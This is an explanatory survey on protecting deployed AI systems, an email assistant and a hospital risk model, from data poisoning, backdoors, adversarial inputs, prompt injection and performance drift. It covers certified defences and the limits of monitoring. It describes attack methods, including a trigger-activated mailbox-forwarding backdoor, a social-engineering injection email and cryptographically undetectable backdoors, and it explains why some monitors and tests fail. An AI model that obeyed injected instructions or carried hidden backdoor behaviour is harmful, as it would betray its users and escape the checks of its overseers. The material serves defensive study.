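# Protecting deployed AI systems against manipulation and performance decay

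## How deployed AI systems are manipulated and how they decay

An AI system that works well at release can stop working well for two broad reasons. Somebody may manipulate it by tampering with the data it learns from or the inputs it receives. Or its accuracy may fall without an attack, because patients, customers or the surrounding software change while the model stays the same. Researchers mostly study these problems separately. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, while maintaining deployed models is part of software engineering. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes this maintenance as data operations and machine-learning operations, the routines for collecting and storing data and for training, testing, releasing, monitoring and retraining models.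 Operators cannot separate the two problems as easily, because a sudden drop in quality may look the same whether an attacker or a software update caused it.

### Two systems from data collection to update

An email assistant and a hospital risk model are two examples of deployed AI systems. The assistant is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) with access to a user's mailbox. It summarises messages and can send replies, so it is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools. The hospital model uses a patient's age, pulse, blood tests and similar data to estimate the probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the ward calls a doctor.

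To build the assistant's model, a company first gathers text from much of the public web. Anyone who can publish a page, or buy an expired domain that a dataset still points to, can put text into the training data. The company then tunes the model on examples and ratings from many people, and a dishonest rater can manipulate it at this stage. Next, a software firm writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt) and connects it to mailboxes and a tool for sending email. EU law calls a party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market a provider, and a party that uses it under its own authority a deployer, so a law office that subscribes to the assistant is a deployer. Once the office starts using it, any stranger who has a lawyer's address can write to the model without breaking into any system. Quality can also decline without an attack when the model's knowledge becomes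 outdated, the office takes on clients who write in another language, or the provider introduces a new version that summarises better but uses the email tool less well.

Fewer outsiders have access to the hospital model. Its developers take past admissions, record who deteriorated, train on most of the cases and test on the rest. An outsider can interfere if some records come from another institution or a contractor, or if the developers start from somebody else's pretrained model. During use, an attacker would need a way to alter the patient's record or scan. I think most hospital engineers would agree that ordinary changes, such as new kinds of patients, new treatments or different laboratory equipment, are a larger danger here than manipulation. These changes begin as soon as the model is in use.

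Updating a deployed model with new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it had learned about older cases, such as a rare condition (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*).

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, maps these risks onto a six-stage life cycle: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, operate and monitor. Risks from data suppliers are present at all six stages. Maliciously modified data can enter from the collection stage onwards, and drift appears only once the system is in use. In practice the stages form a loop, because retraining uses data from daily use, including users' corrections. The agencies therefore call for fresh verification every time new data or feedback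 enters the model.

### Poisoning, backdoors, adversarial inputs and prompt injection

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves. A contractor who prepares hospital records might mark a group of deteriorating patients as stable, and the model would learn to give such patients low risk scores. According to the NSA, $60 can be enough for an effective attack on one large web dataset.

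A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or a circumstance. An assistant with a backdoor could handle ten thousand messages properly, then forward the mailbox when a message contains the trigger phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss this because the testers do not know the phrase. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning must control some of the training data and, later, an input that contains the trigger. A malicious supplier can also build a backdoor directly into a finished model.

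An adversarial input is designed to cause a wrong or unwanted output. The attacker alters the input without changing the model, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers have used such inputs to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. For the hospital, the equivalent would be a scan with a few altered pixels.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text or images that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's intent. Vassilev and colleagues explain that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, a flaw they compare to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. The system prompt, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email arrive as one run of text. An injection need not look technical. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition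 to attack a simulated email assistant. One successful entry read like a note from a harried colleague who wanted a confirmation sent and promised pizza and beer in return.

### Drift, and faults that resemble it

A model predicts an outcome y from inputs x. Drift is a change over time in either P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, or P(y|x), how likely each outcome is for a given input.

P(x) changes when a hospital applies a model trained on younger patients to older ones, an example from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026). Age may relate to risk as before, but the model saw few old patients in training and may have estimated their risk badly. P(y|x) changes when the hospital revises a treatment protocol so that patients with the same blood values receive a drug earlier and fewer of them deteriorate. Unrecorded factors can also change P(y|x). *Robustifying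 and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists genomic alterations and differing standards of care between centres among them. P(x) and P(y|x) can change together, and a remedy designed for only one may then fail.

A model's risk scores can become inaccurate when the outcome it predicts becomes more or less common. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do. Suppose septic patients have the same mix of characteristics in both hospitals, and so do the other patients. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule each patient's odds rise by the same factor. A patient whom the model scores at 20% now has a true risk of 36%, but the ranking of patients by risk does not change.

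Averages can also hide which groups are most affected when a model's performance declines. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examines a heart-failure readmission model moved from a well-resourced academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many people with little other access to care.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* used a statistical method to find that performance fell sharply for patients with many emergency visits. A likely reason is that people use the emergency department for different purposes in the two places, so the same number of visits means something different in each.

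Faults in the surrounding software form a separate category because they need a different remedy. Suppose the laboratory system starts to report blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 180 becomes 10, and the model treats a mildly raised value as a dangerously low one, although neither the patients nor the medicine has changed. The NSA guidance counts a change of units, such as miles to kilometres, as a cause of data drift, and a monitor that compares distributions would raise an alarm. But engineers should repair the conversion rather than retrain the model, because retraining on the faulty numbers would only hide the error.

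The same guidance offers a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests that someone is trying to compromise the model. This seems too simple, because a change of units is abrupt but not malicious, and a backdoor may leave average accuracy unchanged until someone uses the trigger. Engineers can use the speed of a change to decide where to look first, but not to determine its cause.

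### Threat models

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so security engineers write a threat model describing what the attacker knows, controls and wants. An attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters (a white-box attack), to little more than the answers it returns (a black-box attack). The attacker may control the training data, the model, its inputs or outside documents that it will read. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four aims: putting a system out of service, corrupting its outputs, extracting private information and, for systems that generate content, getting round the restrictions on their use.

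Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a competition with an unusually explicit threat model. Participants controlled the subject and body of one email and tried to make an email assistant send a specified word to a specified address or, at the hardest level, send out a profit forecast from another message. They knew how each defence worked and how the assistant retrieved emails, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the sending tool. They could not see the assistant's replies, though they received feedback on which steps of an attack had succeeded.

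For the hospital model, the assumed attacker might instead be a contractor who controls a small part of the training records, knows nothing about the finished model and wants a certain kind of patient to score low. A filter for suspicious emails would not stop that contractor.

### Measuring attacks and measuring quality

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Those are different denominators, and the choice can change the result enormously. The main phase of the email competition drew about 371,000 submissions, and its data support all of these rates:

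| What counts as a success | Counted over | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct email sent, no detection | All submissions | 0.8% |
| Sending tool called, no detection | All submissions | 1.9% |
| Correct email sent, detected or not | All submissions | 6.6% |
| Team eventually succeeds against all defences combined | Teams that tried the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini | 16.6% |
| Team eventually succeeds against a text classifier alone | Teams that tried the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini | 60% |

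These figures are all correct. The rate per submission is low partly because teams submitted many failed attempts before one succeeded. The rate per team is more relevant to a law office worried about a persistent attacker.

An attack on an AI system can reach a high success rate just by being repeated. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The paper identifies a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, therefore could not show which method was better.

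The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is another source of error. Even if it is equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems, it can make one appear clearly safer. Suppose that attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and that an automatic judge is right in 80% of cases for each. If the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first system but also counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the second, it will report 46%.

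The quality of a risk model has at least two parts. One is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who deteriorate above those who do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the proportion of all possible pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not in which the patient who deteriorated has the higher score. If two patients who deteriorated had scores of 30% and 15%, and three who did not had scores of 20%, 10% and 5%, five of the six pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would be 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

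Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, about 20 should deteriorate. If only 12 do, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.6 and the model has overstated the risk. Even if the predictions were accurate, 12 or fewer patients would deteriorate about one time in forty, so a careful hospital would check more patients before acting. If the model gives another 100 patients a 40% risk and 24 deteriorate, it has ranked the two groups correctly but overstated the risk in both.

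AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of a model's estimates. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC is 0.91, and doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is above 10%. If every estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but the model would advise against advanced surgery even for the women at highest risk. Calibration can also worsen unnoticed in practice. Guan and colleagues cite kidney-injury models whose ranking of patients held steady over nine years while their calibration worsened.

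### Four tasks of defence and five kinds of evidence

Defenders can try to prevent a failure, detect it, limit the harm it does and recover from it. Prevention starts with provenance, a record of where data came from and who could have altered it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, lets a developer check that the file has not changed since its publisher computed the code, but it cannot show that the file was clean to begin with.

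Decay is easiest to detect when the correct answers become known soon after each prediction. The hospital can then compare recent performance with performance at release and raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a set margin. While it waits for outcomes, it has to rely on telemetry (operational measurements such as missing inputs and delays) and on shifts in the inputs and the model's scores. An email assistant's decay is harder to detect because nobody routinely marks its summaries as right or wrong.

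Some attacks will get through, so Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to treat the model as an untrusted component. For the assistant, this can mean that ordinary software outside the model blocks any message to an unknown address until the user confirms it, regardless of what the model has read. Recovery often means rolling back to an earlier version after a harmful change. Rollback helps against a bad update, but it helps against poisoning only if the team knows when the poisoning began, and it hardly helps against drift because the earlier version is even more out of date.

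Some of the evidence about these measures comes from mathematical proofs. A proof can certify that an output cannot change under any attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The guarantee does not apply beyond that limit, and widely used learning algorithms have no general security proofs of the kind that cryptographers rely on. The evidence for most defences therefore comes from controlled experiments, which can isolate the effect of one measure but are only as good as the attacks they include. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against that particular defence, and it usually gives a better idea of what a determined opponent could do.

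Long-term measurements track quality in real use, but treatments, patients and software often change at the same time, which makes the cause of any change in quality hard to identify. Case reports establish that a failure has happened outside the laboratory. They are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because organisations choose much of what they disclose unless the law requires a report. Surveys of practitioners can show whether anyone uses the recommended measures, though respondents may describe their own work too favourably.

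## What mathematics can guarantee about poisoning, altered inputs and drift

A certified guarantee can cover every change to an image up to a certain size and still not cover the change an attacker would make. Mathematicians have also proved that some tests for backdoors and drift must fail, however well engineers design them.

### Randomized smoothing against altered inputs

Randomized smoothing protects an image classifier against adversarial changes to its inputs, as long as the changes are small enough. It works with any classifier. Software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise from the same normal distribution to every pixel. It then runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. An attacker's small change only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only some of the answers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via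 Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact maximum share of answers that a change of a given size can alter.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose f classifies a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as A, where p_A is more than half. The attacker then changes the pixel values by δ, a list of changes with length ‖δ‖. g still outputs A if f classifies more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ as A.

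Nobody knows in detail how a large neural network behaves, so the proof uses the worst f consistent with p_A. The old and new clouds of copies have the same shape and differ only in position along δ. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that the worst f separates its answers with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It answers A for every copy on the near side and B for every copy beyond it. No other classifier with the same p_A loses A answers faster as the image moves in that direction.

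This leaves a problem in one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For a share p_A of the original copies to fall on the near side, the cut must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker's change moves the image towards the cut by ‖δ‖, and the share of A answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The certified radius is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

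With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 could reduce the share of A answers from 99% to 63% at worst, so A would still be the majority answer. A change of length 1.5 could reduce it to 25%, which could change the result. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the share of the runner-up. Nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because for every change longer than R, some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer.

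The length ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean, or ℓ2, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each or a thousand pixels by 8 each on the more familiar scale from 0 to 255. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel usually produces a much longer change, although a person would hardly notice it.

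The noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network with σ = 0.5 classified 57% of test images correctly, and 37% were both classified correctly and certified at radius 1. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images were both classified correctly and certified at radius 3.

Software also has to estimate p_A from a sample. If f gives the same answer for all of 100 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. Showing with the same confidence that p_A is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies that all get the same answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15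 seconds, but the software then abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain often.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification that is almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it reports a certified accuracy of 81% at a radius of 3, against 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The radius is an ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. But the method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier. Without a bound on the approximation's error, the radius is an estimate of robustness rather than a guarantee.

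Little of this carries over to the email assistant. A picture stays recognisable when a little noise is added, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "send" to "delete". Software could add noise to the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into, but the radius would then measure distances between those lists, while the attacker chooses whole words. The number of changed words is also a poor guide to meaning. "Do not send the forecast" adds two words to "send the forecast" and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase of either may share hardly any words with it.

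Smoothing can use noise other than Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general account in which the guarantee depends on the noise the designer chooses. Noise that replaces words at random could certify an answer against, say, three replaced words, but rewording a sentence often changes more than three, and a prompt injection can add whole paragraphs. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, does not provide a proof against these larger changes either, because the evidence for it comes from attacks that failed.

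### Partition certificates against poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting to protect against altered training data instead of altered inputs. It divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one sub-model on each group and has the sub-models vote on every new case. Each example's group depends only on a hash of that example, so an attacker who adds one example cannot move the others. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same sub-model.

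One inserted or deleted example therefore affects one sub-model. The proof assumes that this example gives the attacker complete control of the sub-model, but the sub-model has only one vote. Suppose 250 sub-models vote 170 to 80 that a patient is stable. Each sub-model the attacker controls can switch its vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two, so 45 switches produce a tie at 125 to 125. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. If "stable" is class 0, the answer withstands 45 insertions or deletions, and if it is class 1, it withstands 44.

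Altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered record may land in another group. The same lead therefore withstands only 22 altered records. A contractor who prepares several thousand hospital records could easily alter more than that.

The cost is that each sub-model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi measured it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

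| Data and type of attack | Sub-models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood by half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, examples inserted or deleted | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, examples inserted or deleted | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, examples inserted or deleted | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, examples inserted or deleted | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, examples inserted or deleted | 1,000 | 44.5% | Fewer than half certified |
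| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels changed | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Adding sub-models helps only while each one can still learn the task. With the CIFAR-10 training data split into 250 groups, each sub-model trained on about 200 images and was right 35% of the time, so the votes were spread over more classes and the winning class had a smaller lead. Results are far better against attacks that change only labels, because every sub-model can first learn from all the images without their labels. This requires images that the attacker cannot tamper with.

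Splitting data does even more harm when the data describes a network, because it also removes connections. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divided the labels of Cora-ML, a network of research papers, among 100 sub-models, and accuracy fell to just over 20%. Its own training method generally restored accuracy to 70–80%. But when an attacker could poison both labels and connections, the method could use only about ten groups and certified almost nothing against even one change.

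Partitioning may be hard to improve on fundamentally. The Lethal Dose Conjecture holds that if a learner needs n clean examples for a task, the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate in a training set of N is at most proportional to N/n. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Better certificates would then have to come mostly from learners that need less data, although an improvement within that constant factor could still matter a great deal to a hospital.

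The original certificates were more pessimistic than necessary because they assumed that one changed label always captures a sub-model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many changed labels each sub-model withstands, then found the fewest label changes that would capture enough sub-models to change the vote. On CIFAR-10, ten sub-models withstood a median of 219 changed labels, against 173 for a thousand sub-models of the same kind. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 with a different learner.

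A single model in the same study kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi certified no image beyond 500. These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but for real networks they are approximations that improve with width.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended partitioning to language models that choose tools. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the examples to cause a different valid tool call. The highest possible figure with 500 copies voting is about 250, so the copies were nearly unanimous.

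The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One copy took 0.3 seconds to run on a single graphics processor, but running all 500 in turn took 150 seconds. Avoiding that delay takes a lot of parallel hardware. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could let the attacker control all 500 votes.

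Free text is harder to protect than a choice among tools, because one changed word alters the context for every later word. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the sub-models vote on each token (a word or piece of a word) before moving to the next. With 20 sub-models of OLMo-1B trained on people's preferences between answers, basic partitioning certified an average of 6.1 opening tokens against one change to the data and 0.5 against nine. A more elaborate voting rule raised these figures to 8.1 and 0.8, still far fewer tokens than a normal email contains. Certificates against one particular harmful continuation covered more tokens, about 21 against one change and 9 against nine.

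*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that a partition certificate also protects against a backdoor if the trigger would have no effect on a model trained without the attacker's examples. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does not need that condition and certifies against changes to the training data and the later input together. It draws on partitioning, noise added to training examples, and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example. Its experiments use CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so a certificate of this kind for a large language model remains a distant prospect.

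### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

All these certificates against poisoning assume an honest party trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what can happen when a customer has someone else train it. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to build a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing it, such as by altering the final digits of the requested amount, without the bank finding out.

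Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of every application as a possible signature. The checker overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

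This gives the paper's first theorem, which assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can distinguish from it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. Even a tester who reads the model's code cannot find an input on which the two versions disagree, but might notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it.

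The second theorem covers a tester who sees everything, but applies to a much narrower class of models. In random Fourier feature learning, a network has one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company replaces the random numbers with others that have a faint periodic pattern in the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the tampering, even with all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on the assumption that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

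The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, so a clean test result cannot prove a purchased model safe. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that an attacker can hide one from full inspection in a modern language model, where training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to such models. That construction also has a practical weakness for the attacker, since anyone who compares a single altered input with its original can work out the secret and use it on other inputs.

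A customer could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. In the second construction, the company can provide that proof and still plant the backdoor, because it tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the customer would have to check those too. A few rounds of further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard gradient-based training leaves it unchanged.

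Smoothing offers partial protection without detecting the backdoor. Its guarantee holds for every model f, including one built by an attacker. If the trigger changes an input by much less than the noise does, averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input removes the trigger's effect. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and raising the noise to counter it makes the model less accurate for everyone.

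Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Suppose the model gets information about the rule that defines the trigger only from the labels of the poisoned examples. Training that installs the rule has, by definition, learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can learn the rule by running the same training. If no feasible method can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it.

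Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when learning the secret amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem requires the defender to have full access to the model, knowledge of the training procedure and a representative set of labelled triggers. Because it is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, it does not help a company that has never seen a trigger and does not suspect a backdoor. The theorem is consistent with the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose dishonest trainer uses the weights and the random numbers. It suggests that buying a finished model from a stranger carries a risk that training one's own model on a stranger's data does not.

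### Drift that the inputs cannot reveal

No attacker is needed for a similar limit on detecting drift. Suppose the hospital's risk model uses one input, whether a patient's blood lactate is normal or raised. Every month the hospital admits 500 patients of each kind. At first it watches the patients with normal lactate more closely, and then it moves the extra nurses to the other group:

| Lactate | Patients per month | Model's risk score | Deteriorate before the move | Deteriorate after the move |
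|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 10% | 50 | 150 |
| Raised | 500 | 30% | 150 | 50 |

The model was perfectly calibrated before the move, but afterwards its scores are wrong for every patient. Its AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.34, worse than guessing. The hospital still admits 500 patients of each kind, and the model still scores half of all patients at 10% and half at 30%. P(x) is the same, but P(y|x) has changed. The total number of patients who deteriorate is still 200, so counting emergencies across the whole hospital would not reveal the problem either.

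More sophisticated monitoring would not help, because any monitor without outcomes can only compute some quantity T(x) from the inputs. If the distribution of x has not changed, neither has the distribution of T(x). The model's scores, its reported uncertainty and its disagreements with other models are all quantities of this kind. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives this argument and confirms it in two domains, where a change in P(y|x) alone left all of its indicators exactly unchanged.

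A monitor can also miss changes that do affect the inputs. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, studied a standard method that reduces each case to one score and tracks the distribution of the scores. He constructed an example in which the averages of two normally distributed variables can move very far along a certain line without changing the score distribution at all.

To detect a change in P(y|x), the hospital needs either outcomes or an assumption that links the change to the inputs. Outcomes are more reliable, but they often arrive late. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) addresses this common case, in which detection is delayed but still possible. In this example, the hospital would not need many outcomes. Among 50 patients with raised lactate, it would expect 15 to deteriorate but would see about 5. If the model were still right,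 the probability of seeing 5 or fewer would be less than one in a thousand.

One possible assumption, which statisticians call label shift, is that the outcome becomes more or less common while patients with it and patients without it each keep the same mix of characteristics, as in the earlier sepsis example. Suppose 80% of septic patients and 20% of other patients have raised lactate. If 10% of all patients have sepsis, 26% will have raised lactate. If 20% have sepsis, 32% will. The hospital can then work backwards from the lactate results to the sepsis rate without diagnosing anyone. But if a new laboratory machine reads slightly high, the same calculation will wrongly show a rise in sepsis.

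Other methods assume that a harmful change leaves some particular trace in the inputs. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) tracks where new cases fall relative to the boundary where the classifier changes its answer, assuming that shifts there matter most. Practical drift detectors often use signals like this, which can be good early warnings. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that without correct answers, these detectors can catch only drift that also changes P(x). None of them would raise an alarm in the lactate example.

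### Machine-checked definitions of prompt-injection security

Prompt injection needs a different kind of guarantee, because there is no useful way to measure how far a malicious email is from a harmless one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) formally defines what it means for an agent to be secure against prompt injection and presents theorems about which defences meet those definitions. Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, verified the results, which run to about 31,600 lines. Claude models helped write the proofs. The check shows that the theorems follow from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe a real agent.

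A classical definition of security would require that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. This is too strict for a useful assistant. If a lawyer authorises the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, its replies are meant to depend on her private data.

Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that differs only in never obeying instructions in outside content. Both follow the same plan, a fixed list of steps that a trusted component writes before the agent reads any outside content, and both run under the same monitor, ordinary software that allows or refuses each tool call. The real agent leaks if, after the same malicious input, it sends the attacker different messages for two different values of the private data. It is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks, the attacker could also have told those two values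 apart by sending some input to the reference agent.

Suppose an email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant remains relatively secure, because the attacker could have received the same calendar by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, it is no longer relatively secure, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

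The main result, the fence theorem, is that every plan is relatively secure if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads outside content. This holds even if the language model obeys any instruction and puts any private data into its call, because the monitor will refuse the call. If the agent instead reads an email, looks up an account number and only then gives up its sending tool, an injected call can go out before the tool is withdrawn.

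The theorem assumes that each injection consists of a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so when it obeys cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier refusals. If the agent runs indefinitely, the model must eventually stop obeying injections. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their timing. The definition compares only runs that send equal numbers of messages between one reading of outside content and the next, so it can miss information that an attacker gains by counting messages.

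Seven further assumptions concern the surrounding software. They include that all calls and all outside content pass through the monitor, that the attacker cannot see refusals, and that outsiders cannot write to sources the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers would break the last of these.

The theory does not cover many current agents, because their language model chooses each step as it goes and there is no fixed plan to give to a reference agent. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It does not cover injections that cause damage without revealing anything, so an assistant that deletes a whole mailbox on an attacker's instructions could still count as secure.

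Dongol also proved verdicts for 25 small example agents. Asking the user to approve each use of the sending tool fails, because an injected call can use up the approval before the intended message goes out. Asking the user to approve the exact message works, except against an attacker who can observe timing. Spotlighting, which marks outside content as text the model should not obey, fails with any marking because the proof allows for a model that ignores the marks. Spotlighting may still reduce successful attacks on real models, but experiments would have to test that.

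Dongol points out a loophole in the basic definition. Suppose the plan lets any correspondent guess a four-digit code and learn only whether the guess is right. For any two codes, some guess would tell them apart, so the reference agent already distinguishes every pair. An injection that makes the assistant send the entire code then counts as relatively secure, although an honest assistant would have answered only one guess. The fence theorem also holds for a stricter version of the definition that closes this loophole.

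Neither version measures whether the agent is still useful. A monitor that refuses every call would satisfy both. The rule does not hinder an assistant that only summarises email for its user, but an assistant that has to reply after reading a message would lose the tool it needs. Systems that enforce such rules on working agents therefore need separate tests of how many ordinary tasks the agents still complete.

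## Experiments on poisoned training data and stored memory

Since October 2025, experiments have shown that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in large language models of very different sizes. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Any one attacker can supply only a tiny part of the public text these models learn from, so that assumption made the largest models look like the hardest targets. Planting more harmful behaviour has so far taken more poisoned data, and at least one kind of poison has less effect when diluted with clean data.

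### A backdoor from 250 documents

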